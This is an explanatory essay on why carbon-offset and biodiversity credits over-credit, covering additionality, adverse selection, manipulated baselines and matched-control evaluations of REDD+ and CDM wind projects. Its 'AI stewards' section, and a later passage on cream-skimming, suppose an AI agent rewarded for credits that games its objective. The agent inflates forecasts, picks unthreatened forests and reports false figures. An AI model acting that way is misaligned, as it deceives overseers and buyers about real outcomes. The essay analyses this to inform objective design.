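# What carbon offset and biodiversity credit failures teach about specifying objectives for AI stewards

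## How credits work and what an AI steward is

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that protects a forest, burns methane from a landfill or hands out efficient cookstoves can earn credits and sell them. When a buyer uses a credit to compensate for its own emissions, the credit is called an offset. Biodiversity credits apply the same idea to habitats and species.

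*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) dates the first voluntary offset to 1989. Trade grew quickly in the mid-2000s with the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let richer countries count emission cuts they had paid for in developing countries. The CDM and a smaller related scheme, Joint Implementation, have since issued about 3.3 billion credits, and the four largest independent programmes have issued another 1.9 billion.

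The buyer of a credit is supposed to get less harm than there would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe that reduction directly, so buyers pay for a calculated estimate of it. Researchers later compared the estimates for many credited projects with better ones, and found that most of the credits they checked probably represented no real reduction. People who build AI systems have a similar problem. They must write down an objective so that an agent pursuing it hard also delivers what they wanted. The problem is most serious for an AI steward, an AI agent with continuing responsibility for an environmental or social objective, such as keeping a forest standing.

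### From project to buyer

To earn credits for a forest project, its developer (a company, a charity or the landowner) picks a methodology, a rulebook for calculating the benefit of one type of project, and writes a plan that follows it. An auditor checks the plan. A registry, the body that sets the crediting rules, then decides whether to accept the project. Verra and Gold Standard are the two largest registries in the voluntary market. Once the project has run for a while, an auditor checks the claimed results, and the registry issues credits into the developer's account. A buyer pays the developer for the credits, often through a broker, and then "retires" them, which takes them out of circulation so that nobody else can use the same tonnes.

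The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline harm − observed harm − deductions for leakage and reversal risk

The baseline is an estimate of the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. Observed harm is the harm that did happen inside the project's boundary. Leakage is harm that the project pushes outside that boundary, as when a logging company moves to the next valley. A reversal is the later loss of a benefit that has already earned credits, as when a protected forest burns. To cover reversals, registries usually hold back some of each forest project's credits in a common reserve, which works like an insurance fund. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) gives the emission reduction achieved as I = B − (P + L), where B is the baseline emissions, P the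 project's own emissions and L the leakage. This formula leaves out reversals.

The running example is an invented reserve with 10,000 hectares of forest and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The forest is forecast to lose 200 hectares a year without protection, but with the project it loses 50. Each hectare holds 400 tonnes of CO2, so the project apparently prevents 150 × 400 = 60,000 tonnes of emissions a year and earns 60,000 credits, assuming no deductions for now. A satellite can measure the 50 hectares lost, but no instrument can verify the 200, because it is a forecast of what would have happened without the project.

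Under the fee schedule Verra (2026) published in July, the developer of such a project would pay $750 to open an account and $750 a year to keep it, $1,500 to list the project and $3,750 for the review before registration. Each later review of results costs $2,500, plus a $2,500 advance on the main charge. That charge is a levy of $0.23 on every tonne claimed, which comes to $13,800 a year for the reserve. Whoever transfers or retires the credits pays two cents for each. The auditor also pays Verra $5,000 a year for approval under a single programme, and is paid by the developer whose figures it checks. *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025*, a market summary from the financial data company MSCI, gives an average 2025 price of $3.50, at which the reserve's 60,000 credits would bring in $210,000.

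So the developer earns more when the number is higher, and it also pays the people who approve the number. Registries have a similar but weaker interest. Romm and colleagues point out that registries compete for market share and charge fees per account and per credit, which gives them little reason to tighten their rules. Verra's current fee schedule reduces this problem slightly because the levy depends on the tonnes a developer claims. A developer that claims 100,000 tonnes and receives only 50,000 credits still owes $23,000, so Verra loses no levy on that request by halving the claim. It could still lose the developer's next project to a more generous competitor.

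Buyers can't be relied on to correct these problems, because every credit counts as one tonne on paper whatever its quality, and buyers can't test a credit as they would test steel. A company that only needs to report a certain number of tonnes does best by buying the cheapest ones. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 companies that retired the most credits from the largest registries between 2020 and 2023. It found that about 87% of the credits these companies retired came from project types with a high risk of over-crediting, or issuing more credits than the benefit achieved.

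### Carbon credits, biodiversity offsets and biodiversity credits

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne saved in Peru helps the climate as much as a tonne saved in Poland. Carbon credits can therefore all be measured in the same unit. Some buyers need credits to meet a legal obligation, and the rest buy them voluntarily.

Where the law requires biodiversity offsets, a builder who destroys habitat must create or restore habitat, on the site or elsewhere, to make up for that specific damage. In England, for instance, most new developments since 2024 must leave habitat at least 10% better off, as measured by a government metric. The law creates the demand for offsets, and the metric determines how much habitat the builder must create or restore.

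Voluntary biodiversity credits have no such obligation behind them. A buyer pays for a measured improvement, such as a hectare of habitat in better condition, and can tell customers about it, usually without claiming to have cancelled any damage. Each scheme defines its own unit. A credit with no real improvement behind it wastes the buyer's money, and if it is used as an offset, it also allows real damage somewhere else.

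### What the credits delivered

Probst and colleagues provide the best single summary of the carbon record. From about 65,000 search results, they kept 65 studies that used either a randomised trial or a credible comparison, such as similar land or households outside the project, or the same plant before it could earn credits. Fourteen of these studies covered 2,346 carbon projects. The other 51 examined similar work that earned no credits, and the team used them only to help interpret the results.

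For each project they estimated an "offset achievement ratio", A × I / C. C is the number of credits issued and I is the reduction achieved, as above. A is an additionality factor between 0 and 1. A benefit is additional if it would not have occurred without the payment. If the owner of the invented reserve had always meant to protect it, A would be zero and none of the 60,000 credits would represent an additional reduction, however carefully someone had measured the trees. The team then averaged the ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects with more credits.

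Registries and other issuing bodies had issued 972 million credits of the types covered. About 812 million of these probably did not represent real emissions reductions, leaving roughly one in six that probably did.

| Project type | Credits that were probably real | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% | Plants' waste gas output with and without crediting |
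| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 48 projects against similar forest outside them |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial waste gas | 16% | Plants' output with and without extra credits, and standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | One randomised trial; recalculated claims for 51 projects |
| Improved forest management, United States | 0% | 106 projects against similar forest or past harvests |
| Wind power, China | 0% | 1,494 CDM wind farms against others built without CDM money |

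Probst and colleagues entered zero in both cases because the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction, but the true effect could be small and positive. This matters for the total because wind power, forest management and avoided deforestation together make up 722 million of the 812 million missing tonnes. Only a large undetected effect would change the general picture, though.

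The figure for avoided deforestation is also less exact than it looks. Two research teams independently assessed the same 26 projects. One estimated a ratio of 10.5% and the other 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated (r = 0.4). The estimates depend heavily on which patches of forest a team chooses for comparison. They are too uncertain to rank individual projects, but both teams estimated that the group as a whole achieved far less than it had claimed. A few projects in the wider sample delivered more than their credits claimed.

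The sample covers only 19% of all credits issued by the main programmes. The team found no studies that met its standard for landfill gas, industrial manufacturing or carbon capture, and none that focused on Africa alone. The wind results come from China, and the forest management results come from a single Californian rulebook. For cookstoves and avoided deforestation, the team assumed the studied projects were representative and applied its ratios to every credit issued under the same methodologies. Its calculation ignores reversals and double counting, where two parties claim the same tonne, and only partly accounts for leakage. These last omissions mostly make the projects look better than they are. For example, one study of 57 forestry projects found that developers had received 26.5% more credits than they would have with a proper allowance for reversal risk.

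For these reasons Probst and colleagues call 812 million a lower bound, which seems right as a count of empty credits. But the data don't show that the one-in-six rate also applies to the other four-fifths of the market, which could be better or worse. The closest thing to a check is a 2016 analysis of CDM projects for the European Commission, which used a different approach. By its estimate, 85% of the projects covered were unlikely to have delivered reductions that were both additional and not overestimated, and 2% were highly likely to have done so.

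Romm and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature a year later, are harsher. They find that the most widely used programmes overstate their effect, often by a factor of five to ten or more. Warnings go back 25 years, and reform has not fixed the problem. California designed its programme to avoid the CDM's troubles, but researchers found large-scale over-crediting there too. Romm and colleagues conclude that the faults are systematic, not limited to a few bad actors, and probably intractable for forest protection, forest management, renewable energy and soil carbon. They are more hopeful about landfill gas and some rigorous approaches to cookstoves. These projects also receive too many credits now, but better measurement and cautious accounting could plausibly fix that.

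"Intractable" is a prediction based on evidence about rules, many of which have since changed. Prices offer slight evidence that buyers have changed too. According to MSCI, the average credit price fell from $4.30 to $3.50 between 2024 and 2025, while the price of credits with its better ratings rose from $5.60 to $6.80. However, MSCI sells those ratings, and the premium shows only that buyers will pay more for a good rating. Studies with proper comparisons would be needed to establish whether the tonnes behind those credits are more real.

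The carbon credit market is modest, and estimates of its size differ. MSCI counts 294 million credits issued by 18 registries in 2025 and 202 million retired, and puts the market's value at about $1.4 billion. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) reports that issuance rose 8% that year, and *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions*, a summary of the bank's annual report, gives the total as 432 million. Most of the gap arises because the bank includes government schemes. Independent schemes make up around 70% of its total, or about 300 million credits, which is close to MSCI's count.

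Estimates differ on whether retirements rose or fell. MSCI reports a 3% rise. World Bank figures cited in Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* show a fall from 257 million to 230 million. Stone's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* cites a third estimate, from the ratings firm Sylvera, of 168 million retired, down 4.5%, in a market worth just over $1 billion. There is a glut of credits by any of these estimates. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) puts the pool of unretired credits at almost a billion tonnes in 2024, or four to six years' worth of use.

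### Goals, proxies and four causes of over-crediting

A goal is what someone wants, and a proxy is the measure they reward in its place. In carbon crediting, the goal is less carbon in the air than there would have been otherwise, and the proxy is the output of the crediting formula. A proxy can track its goal quite well as long as nobody has a reason to influence it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that this relationship tends to break down once people start using the measure as a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but a more familiar example is schools teaching to the test. Mathematical versions of the law describe in more detail when the relationship breaks down and how badly.

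Over-crediting is the form that this breakdown takes in credit markets, and it has at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

Some over-crediting is honest error. Certain cookstove rulebooks rely on efficiency ratings from laboratories, where conditions differ from those in real kitchens. Romm and colleagues note that the operators of Norway's Sleipner gas field, the oldest offshore site for storing CO2, overreported what they had stored by about 30% between 2017 and 2021 because of faulty monitoring equipment. Honest errors should lead to under-crediting as well, and a few do. A newer rulebook for nitric acid plants, for example, probably gives them too few credits. But errors across this market lean so heavily toward over-crediting that honest error cannot be the only cause.

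Self-selection of projects can produce that bias. California's forest programme often used the average carbon stock for a region's forest type as the baseline. Landowners whose forests already held more than the average could join and collect credits for the difference without changing how they managed the land. In a study of 90 such projects, which Probst and colleagues include, the enrolled land had been logged more lightly than average for decades before the projects began. The error came from which owners chose to sign up, and each of them may have reported every tree correctly.

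Gaming within the rules takes more effort. A developer can choose the most generous methodology, or the reference data that give the highest baseline. Some chemical plants in Russia sharply increased their output of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Romm and colleagues quote a former developer's complaint that rule-writers seem to forget the "1,000 smart people next door" who will try to game the rules.

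Fraud means making false statements, such as reporting stoves that nobody delivered or survey answers that nobody gave. In 2023 the chief executive of United Airlines called the majority of offsets fraud, which was probably too strong. Probst and colleagues attribute the missing tonnes mainly to self-selection, favourable assumptions and poor methods, although comparing credits with results cannot by itself show what anyone intended. An inspector can catch a developer who invents stoves, but could spend a week in an enrolled Californian forest and find nothing wrong, because the trees are all there.

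### AI stewards

An AI agent is software that pursues an objective over many steps, choosing its own actions. It becomes a steward when someone gives it ongoing responsibility for an environmental or social objective, a measure of success and some power to act. The steward of the invented reserve might plan patrols, spend a budget on payments to nearby villages, commission satellite images and file the yearly report, with people checking on it from time to time.

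Software already does parts of this job. PAWS, which helps plan ranger patrols, uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares, and rangers have tried it in Uganda and Cambodia. CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to choose which areas to protect on a limited budget. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recommend land-use changes that would lower emissions while converting as little land as possible. SpeciesNet, which Google released in 2025, helps with monitoring by identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. All of these tools measure or advise, and people decide what to do with the output. A single agent with the budget and authority to run a reserve on its own still appears to be only a proposal. Building one would mostly mean connecting tools like these and giving the combined system permission to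 act.

Suppose someone does grant it and rewards the steward for credits earned. The four causes of over-crediting then apply fairly directly. The steward might make an honest error, such as relying on a wrong carbon map. If it can choose which forests to take on, it will score best with forests that were never in danger but were forecast to lose a lot of tree cover. It might report false figures. It might also do things that the rules permit but the people who wrote them would object to. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose.

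A steward can earn the reserve more credits by raising the estimates than by protecting more forest. If it halves the actual loss of forest, from 50 hectares a year to 25, the reserve earns 70,000 credits instead of 60,000. That is hard work, requiring patrols and negotiations, some of which will probably fail. If the steward instead supplies data that raise the forecast loss by a quarter, from 200 hectares to 250, the reserve earns 80,000 credits with no change in the forest. Raising the estimate of carbon per hectare by a quarter yields 75,000. An agent that compares these options only by credits earned would start with the forecast.

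## Additionality, and paying for what would have happened anyway

If a steward can choose which forests to enrol, it can get credit without changing the forecast or providing any additional benefit. It only has to pick a forest that nobody was going to cut and report accurately on every tree in it.

Economists define the effect of a payment as a difference between two outcomes. Let Y(1) be the forest that a landowner leaves standing if someone pays for it, and Y(0) the forest that the same landowner leaves standing if nobody does:

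effect of the payment = Y(1) − Y(0)

Only one of these outcomes happens, so nobody can measure the effect on a single owner directly. Researchers can estimate the average effect for a large group by comparing it with a similar group that received nothing. A registry has a harder job because it must decide about one project at a time, often before the project starts.

In the crediting formula, a project that isn't additional looks like any other project whose baseline is too high. Suppose the invented reserve was forecast to lose 200 hectares a year without the project, but would really have lost 120. It lost only 50, so the project saved 70 hectares but earned too many credits. If the owner had always meant to protect the forest, the true baseline is 50 and the project saved nothing. The first error comes from a poor forecast, while the second depends on who joined the scheme and whether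 the money changed what they did, and can occur even when the forecast is right for the region as a whole.

### Who accepts the money

In a hypothetical example, 100 landowners each have trees that hold one tonne of carbon dioxide. Eighty never meant to log and will accept any price for a promise not to. The other 20 will log unless they are each paid $30.

A scheme that offers $10 a credit signs up only the 80 sellers who would have done the same without payment, so it spends $800 and changes nothing. At $30, all 100 join. The scheme then spends $3,000, but only one credit in five is real, so each of the 20 real tonnes costs $150. This is adverse selection. Sellers who give up nothing can always accept a lower price than those who give something up, so the sellers keenest to join are the ones the buyer has least reason to want.

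Paying more doesn't reduce the net increase in emissions if buyers use the credits as offsets, because a higher price attracts landowners who would cut emissions only if paid but doesn't drive out those who would have done so anyway. At $10, buyers emit 80 extra tonnes and landowners save none. At $30, buyers emit 100 extra tonnes and landowners save 20, so the net increase is still 80 tonnes.

Buyers who lower their offers to account for bad credits can make matters worse. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a tonne that was certainly real. If the buyer knows that one credit in five is real but can't tell which, they offer $20. That is too little for the 20 owners who would log, so they leave the market, and the only credits still on sale come from owners who would not have logged anyway.

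Since 20 of the 100 owners would log, a registry could credit each owner who joins with the average, a fifth of a credit, which gives the right total if all 100 join. But an owner who would otherwise log then needs a price of $150 per credit to receive $30. At any lower price, only the other 80 join, and they receive 16 credits without changing what they do. California's regional averages had a similar fault.

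Auctions have the same weakness, because low bids tend to come from people with little to give up. In the US Conservation Reserve Program, farmers bid for government payments to take land out of production. Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, linked the bids to satellite records of land use and compared farmers on either side of the cut-off for winning. Three out of four winners near the cut-off were not additional, though the share could be different among those who won easily.

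In Australia, landholders can earn credits for helping native forest to regrow. Romm and colleagues cite one study that found a significant risk that a large majority of these projects earn credits for growth that would have happened anyway, and another that found limited evidence of any regrowth. Rain makes additionality harder to judge, because trees and shrubs in dry country can spread after several wet years whatever the landholder does. Greener land in a project area is therefore weak evidence that the project caused the growth, unless someone compares it with similar land outside.

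### Wind farms with and without credits

Additionality is unusually easy to assess for wind power, because a few measurable factors largely determine whether a wind farm makes money. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits under the CDM.

For every registered farm, the team looked for an unregistered one built in the same state and year that was smaller, had less wind and was farther from the electricity grid. If a developer had thought the worse site worth building on without credits, the better site would surely have attracted a developer too. The team used this comparison instead of trying to work out what each farm earned. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat had CDM support. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed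 a 7.5-megawatt farm that year without it, at a site with weaker wind and three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Calel and colleagues found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 registered farms. Those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, or about 27 million tonnes. The method identifies only the most obvious cases, since a farm could have been profitable without credits but have no inferior neighbour to compare it with. Analysts had also expected the CDM to work well in India, because high upfront costs seemed to be holding wind power back.

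The team then compared the CDM's choices with a lottery that picked the same number of farms each year at random. The lottery chose fewer of these obviously profitable farms than the CDM did in about two draws out of three, and it gave them fewer credits in 996 draws out of 1,000.

The most serious objection is that registered farms might have faced costs that the data don't show, perhaps from an awkward site or a difficult local government. Calel and colleagues tried stricter comparisons to allow for this. When they required the unregistered farm to have at most half the size and wind yield of the registered one and to be at least twice as far from the grid, more than 5 million credits still went to farms that failed the test. Comparing only farms in the same village and year left about 4 million such credits.

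They also checked their assumptions against around 200 approved applications that had no matching wind farm, perhaps because the developers gave up on projects that would have lost money even with credits. If the method works, few of those proposals should look obviously profitable. Only 6.8% did, compared with 54% of the registered farms that developers built.

The comparison with a lottery is less certain than the basic finding, because credits may have let some developers build bigger farms than they otherwise would have. The assumption most favourable to the CDM is that, without credits, each farm would have been only as large as the next biggest inferior one nearby. On that assumption, 8 million credits still went to capacity that needed no help, but the lottery did better than the CDM in only about 30% of draws. The CDM may also have helped establish an industry that benefited later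 developers. But to make up for the empty credits, each credit given to the remaining farms would have had to prevent 2.12 tonnes of emissions.

China has far more CDM credits, but this type of comparison is harder there. Calel and colleagues considered studying China but could not identify any wind farm there without CDM support. The study behind Probst and colleagues' estimate of zero for Chinese wind did find a comparison group, and its result is consistent with the Indian evidence.

 

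### Why screening tests fail

The CDM had an investment test meant to exclude such farms. The test compares a project's expected rate of return with a benchmark, the return an investor would normally require. A project counts as additional if its expected return is below the benchmark without credit income and above it with that income.

Say a wind farm costs $100 million and will earn $13 million a year indefinitely, a return of 13%. The benchmark is 12%, so the farm needs no help and should fail the test. But suppose the developer forecasts slightly weaker winds and slightly higher running costs, and puts annual earnings at $11 million. The forecast return is now 11%, and another $1.5 million a year from credits would lift it to 12.5%. The farm passes because of a 15% change in a forecast that only the developer can make well.

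Calel and colleagues report that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations, and that the authorities could not verify the results even when developers gave full details. A barrier test is no harder to pass. The developer must show that something other than low profit, such as a lack of lenders or skilled workers, would have stopped the project. Almost any large project faces obstacles, and the developer chooses which to describe. According to leaked diplomatic cables that the team cites, developers in India had to secure finance before they applied, so they had already overcome one of the most obvious barriers.

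Reviewers had little chance of catching errors, and some were judging projects on grounds other than additionality. India's national authority assessed their contribution to sustainable development, and one official publicly admitted that it took developers at their word on additionality. Large wind farms in windy places contribute the most electricity and are also the most likely to go ahead without credits. The CDM's Executive Board, which made the final decision, received 7,808 requests between September 2004 and December 2013, about three per working day, and approved more than 95% of them.

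Calel and colleagues could link 124 unsuccessful applications for credits to wind farms that developers went on to build, so for these farms we can see what happened without credits. Even so, only 43% of them would have met the team's definition of an obviously profitable farm, compared with 54% of the registered ones. The review process seems to have made the selection worse.

A more accurate test would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. If a test passed 90% of the owners who would log and only 30% of those who wouldn't, then in the example of 100 landowners and a price of $30, it would let through 18 genuine sellers and 24 others. Most of the credits would still be empty, because only 20 of the owners would log, and even a moderate error rate among the other 80 lets through more than 20 of them.

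A registry can avoid some of the problem by judging whole project types, since a developer can't easily misreport the economics of an entire industry. In August 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which awards a quality label to credits, refused the label to credits issued under existing renewable energy methodologies because of doubts about additionality. The decision affected nearly a third of the credits then trading on the voluntary market, Eco-Business reported, and certifiers warned against a blanket approach. Their warning is reasonable, because a ban on a whole category also excludes any wind farm that does need the money.

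### Additional projects that raise emissions

The CDM's screening was stricter among Chinese manufacturers, but emissions still rose at the firms that sold credits, compared with similar firms that never applied. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) found a relative increase of 49% after the firms' projects began. The applications had forecast a cut of about 20%, according to VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), a summary by the same three economists. Many of the projects were efficiency upgrades, such as equipment to recover waste heat. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so the increase came from firms producing more.

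Most of that growth would have happened without the projects. In the team's model, selection accounts for 35 of the 49 percentage points, and the projects caused the other 14. A 2024 draft by Chen and colleagues had put the split at 40 and 9, which suggests that the exact shares depend on modelling choices, though selection accounts for most of the growth in both versions.

According to the draft, careful screening can select for growth. The Board tried to reject projects that looked profitable. In the sample, 56% of proposals succeeded, and a firm's chance of approval fell by 4.4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in its stated return. But a firm that expects to expand quickly has good reason to buy efficient equipment even when it is expensive. The Board could see a rough signal of the cost but knew nothing about the firm's growth plans, so it tended to approve firms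 that had expensive projects and would go on to grow quickly.

The draft estimates that 64% of the registered firms were additional in the usual sense, meaning that they would not have invested without the CDM. The scheme increased these firms' emissions instead of delivering the promised reduction, because the equipment it paid for made production cheaper and the firms produced more. Payments to the remaining firms changed nothing, because those firms would have bought the equipment anyway.

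Chen and colleagues also simulated a stricter Board. As it raised its standards, the share of credits going to non-additional firms stayed at around 30%, because the tougher rule discouraged additional and non-additional firms in roughly equal proportion. The existing rule already rejected 39% of additional applicants, and 44% of the firms that would have been additional never applied, because applying was expensive and might fail. These figures come from a model of one country's manufacturers and don't prove that stricter screening fails everywhere, but they show why a regulator can't assume it will leave a larger share of additional firms.

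Past behaviour may not reveal this kind of selection. Liu and Martin (2016) identified the Indian manufacturers behind more than 600 CDM projects and, after allowing for size and industry, found no sign that firms with falling emissions were more likely to apply. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms sell credits for a decline already under way. But it is compatible with the Chinese results, where firms differed mainly in the growth they expected.

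A non-additional project can still affect emissions. Globus-Harris and Karney (2026), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, give the example of a wind turbine that would have been built without credits. If the credit price later rises, its operator may cut maintenance downtime to sell more power, and standard accounting would miss that gain. In their theoretical model of a whole economy, fully additional projects can also increase total emissions by changing prices elsewhere. Whether a project would have gone ahead anyway therefore only partly indicates how much the payment changed emissions.

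### Predicting outcomes and estimating effects

Social programmes can reward the wrong cases in the same way. Suppose a job-training centre has 100 places and its funding depends on how many trainees find work. Among recent graduates, 80% would find work without training and 85% with it. Among people who have been unemployed for years, 20% would find work without training and 40% with it. If the centre fills its places with graduates, 85 will find work, five of them because of the training. If it fills them with the long-term unemployed, only 40 will find work, but 20 of them because of the training. A centre that wants to keep its funding will recruit graduates. Critics of US job-training programmes that reward local centres for trainees' employment have long worried about this practice, known as cream-skimming.

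An AI agent rewarded for outcomes could likewise learn to choose easy cases without any intention to cheat, because doing so would raise its score during training. It may also be better at this than a human manager, since machine learning is good at predicting who will succeed. In a credit market, landowners select themselves because they know their own plans, but a steward with good satellite data could work out which forests are safe and select those.

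Sending help to the cases with the worst predicted outcomes is the obvious correction, but it can also fail. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied an experiment at community colleges in New York, where students must renew their applications for federal financial aid each year. In 2017 the experimenters randomly assigned half of 25,167 students to receive extra reminders by text and email. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

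The researchers then asked which students a college should contact if it could contact only half. They used a causal forest to estimate how the effect of the reminders varied between different kinds of student. This method repeatedly splits people into groups by characteristics such as age and grades, looking for the splits where the treatment's effect differs most between groups, and averages the results of thousands of attempts. Because reminders were assigned at random, the team could check any targeting rule by taking the students it would have chosen and comparing those who received reminders with those who didn't. They tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it.

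Contacting the half with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68% of the gain from contacting everyone. Contacting a random half would have achieved 50% on average. Contacting the students least likely to apply, who might seem to need the reminders most, would have achieved less than a third. Many of those students were apparently too far from applying for a text message to make a difference.

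The rule that did best, with around 75% of the gain, used a simple model of how a reminder works:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βt

Here p is the chance that a student applies, α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, and t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 otherwise. The reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds, but it changes p most for students whose chance of applying is near 50%. With β at 0.25, which roughly matches the 2017 result, a reminder raises a 50% chance to about 56%, and a 5% or 95% chance by about one percentage point.

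Choosing easy cases isn't always wasteful. In this experiment, contacting the students most likely to apply worked well, and for larger groups it did better than the causal forest. Few of those students were certain to apply, so a reminder could still change what they did. The 80 landowners never meant to log, so paying them achieved nothing. Whether likely successes make good targets depends on the treatment and the people, and Athey and colleagues could find out only because the experiment had left some students without reminders.

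The steward of the invented reserve would face the same choice if it had enough rangers to patrol just one of three zones, each covering 1,000 hectares:

| Zone | Yearly loss without patrols | Yearly loss with patrols | Forest saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interior | 1 hectare | 1 hectare | 0 hectares |
| Edge near villages | 60 hectares | 20 hectares | 40 hectares |
| Land around an illegal mine | 90 hectares | 85 hectares | 5 hectares |

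A steward rewarded for the share of patrolled forest still standing would send its rangers to the interior, where almost every tree would still be standing. A steward told to protect the most threatened forest would send its rangers to the mine and save five hectares. The villages are the right choice, but the steward can't learn this from a forecast of where trees will fall. To learn what patrols change, it needs records from comparable places that rangers did not patrol.

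## Baselines set by forecasts that the seller can influence

Researchers evaluating a forest project also need comparable forest without a project. Suppose they find unprotected forest in the same country as the invented reserve, equally steep, remote and close to recent clearings. After the project begins, that forest loses trees at a rate equivalent to 70 hectares a year over an area the size of the reserve, while the reserve loses 50. The project therefore saves 20 hectares a year, not the 150 implied by its baseline of 200, and only 20 × 400 = 8,000 of its 60,000 credits are real. The other 52,000 exist because the baseline was 130 hectares a year too high.

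A baseline can be too high because a forecast turned out wrong, because the developer chose favourable evidence, or because someone changed their behaviour to influence the measurement. All three can happen in one project. Suppose forest like the reserve lost 100 hectares a year in the decade before the project, and the rate fell to 70 when the government cracked down on illegal clearing. A developer who expected the old rate to continue would have made an honest mistake. This developer instead based the forecast on a valley with a new road, where the equivalent loss was 180 hectares a year. The reserve's owner also had land in that valley and, expecting to sell credits, cleared more of it during the years used to set the baseline, which raised the figure to 200.

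| Cause | Change in the baseline (hectares a year) | Empty credits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that missed the crackdown | 70 to 100 | 12,000 |
| Choice of the valley with the road | 100 to 180 | 32,000 |
| Extra clearing before the project | 180 to 200 | 8,000 |

Better forecasting would remove only the 12,000, because even an accurate model of the wrong valley gives the wrong baseline for the reserve. The extra clearing would be hard to tell from other clearing afterwards, because the trees were really cut and the satellites recorded the loss correctly.

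### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

REDD+ projects earn credits by reducing deforestation and forest degradation. Under Verra's early methodologies, a developer chose a reference area, measured past forest loss there and used a model to predict how much forest the project area would lose without the project. This baseline is a prediction, although Verra stresses that it issues credits only for reductions that projects have already delivered.

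Independent researchers can wait and see what happens to similar forest elsewhere. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did this for 40 projects in nine countries using matched controls, which are untreated places chosen for their similarity to the treated ones. The researchers sampled satellite pixels, each about 30 metres across, at 250-metre intervals inside each project. They matched each pixel with one outside the project, in the same country and type of habitat, that was closest in elevation, slope, and distance from the nearest town and from recent clearings. Both pixels had to have been undisturbed forest for at least ten years. The researchers excluded a 10-kilometre belt around each project, in case loggers had moved there.

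To check the matches, they calculated a standardised difference for each characteristic:

(average for the controls − average for the project) / typical spread of the values

The team accepted differences smaller than 0.25 in either direction. It excluded ten other projects because it could not find good enough matches for them. For the rest, it compared how much forest the project pixels and their matches lost over the next five years.

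The synthetic control method compares a project with a weighted mixture of other places. West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, applied it to 12 projects, using rural properties elsewhere in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project they looked for the mixture whose past forest loss best followed the project's own. Then they kept the weights fixed and watched what happened to those properties:

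loss without the project = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ

Each D is the loss on one property in a given year, and the weights w add up to 1. If the best match for the reserve were 50% of one property, 30% of a second and 20% of a third, and the three properties later lost 60, 80 and 80 hectares, the estimate would be 30 + 24 + 16 = 70 hectares.

West and colleagues tested the method by fitting the weights to some of the years before each project and predicting the others, which worked reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. They also ran placebo tests, which applied the same calculation to properties that had no project. Any effect found on those properties must be an error, so the size of these errors shows how large a real effect has to be to stand out.

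Both methods account for events that nobody foresaw. If beef prices fall or a government starts enforcing its forest laws, the comparison forest changes too. Neither method can rule out an unmeasured difference between the project and the comparison forest.

### What forest projects achieved

In the Brazilian study, only four of the 12 projects consistently lost less forest than their synthetic controls, and only one of those differences was larger than chance would explain, judging by the placebo tests. Eleven of the 12 baselines overstated forest loss.

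Much of that was bad forecasting. The 11 baselines assumed that past deforestation would continue, but Brazil sharply reduced deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so projects could claim credit for a decline that also happened outside them. Historical baselines can also be too low, as when deforestation in the region surged in 2019. Only the Suruí project, in an Indigenous territory, had a baseline that was not too high. Its developers had worked with local people to model how clearing might change. But the project did badly because it could not keep out illegal loggers and miners.

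A later study, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023), covered 26 sites in six countries. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed.

The matched pixels give a more favourable result. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that deforestation was 47% lower inside the 40 projects than in the matching forest, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 68%. The projects could still have been heavily over-credited, because most of these forests faced little danger and the average reduction was only about 0.2% of the forest a year. In the invented reserve, cutting the loss from 70 hectares to 50 is a 29% reduction, but it justifies only 13% of the credits.

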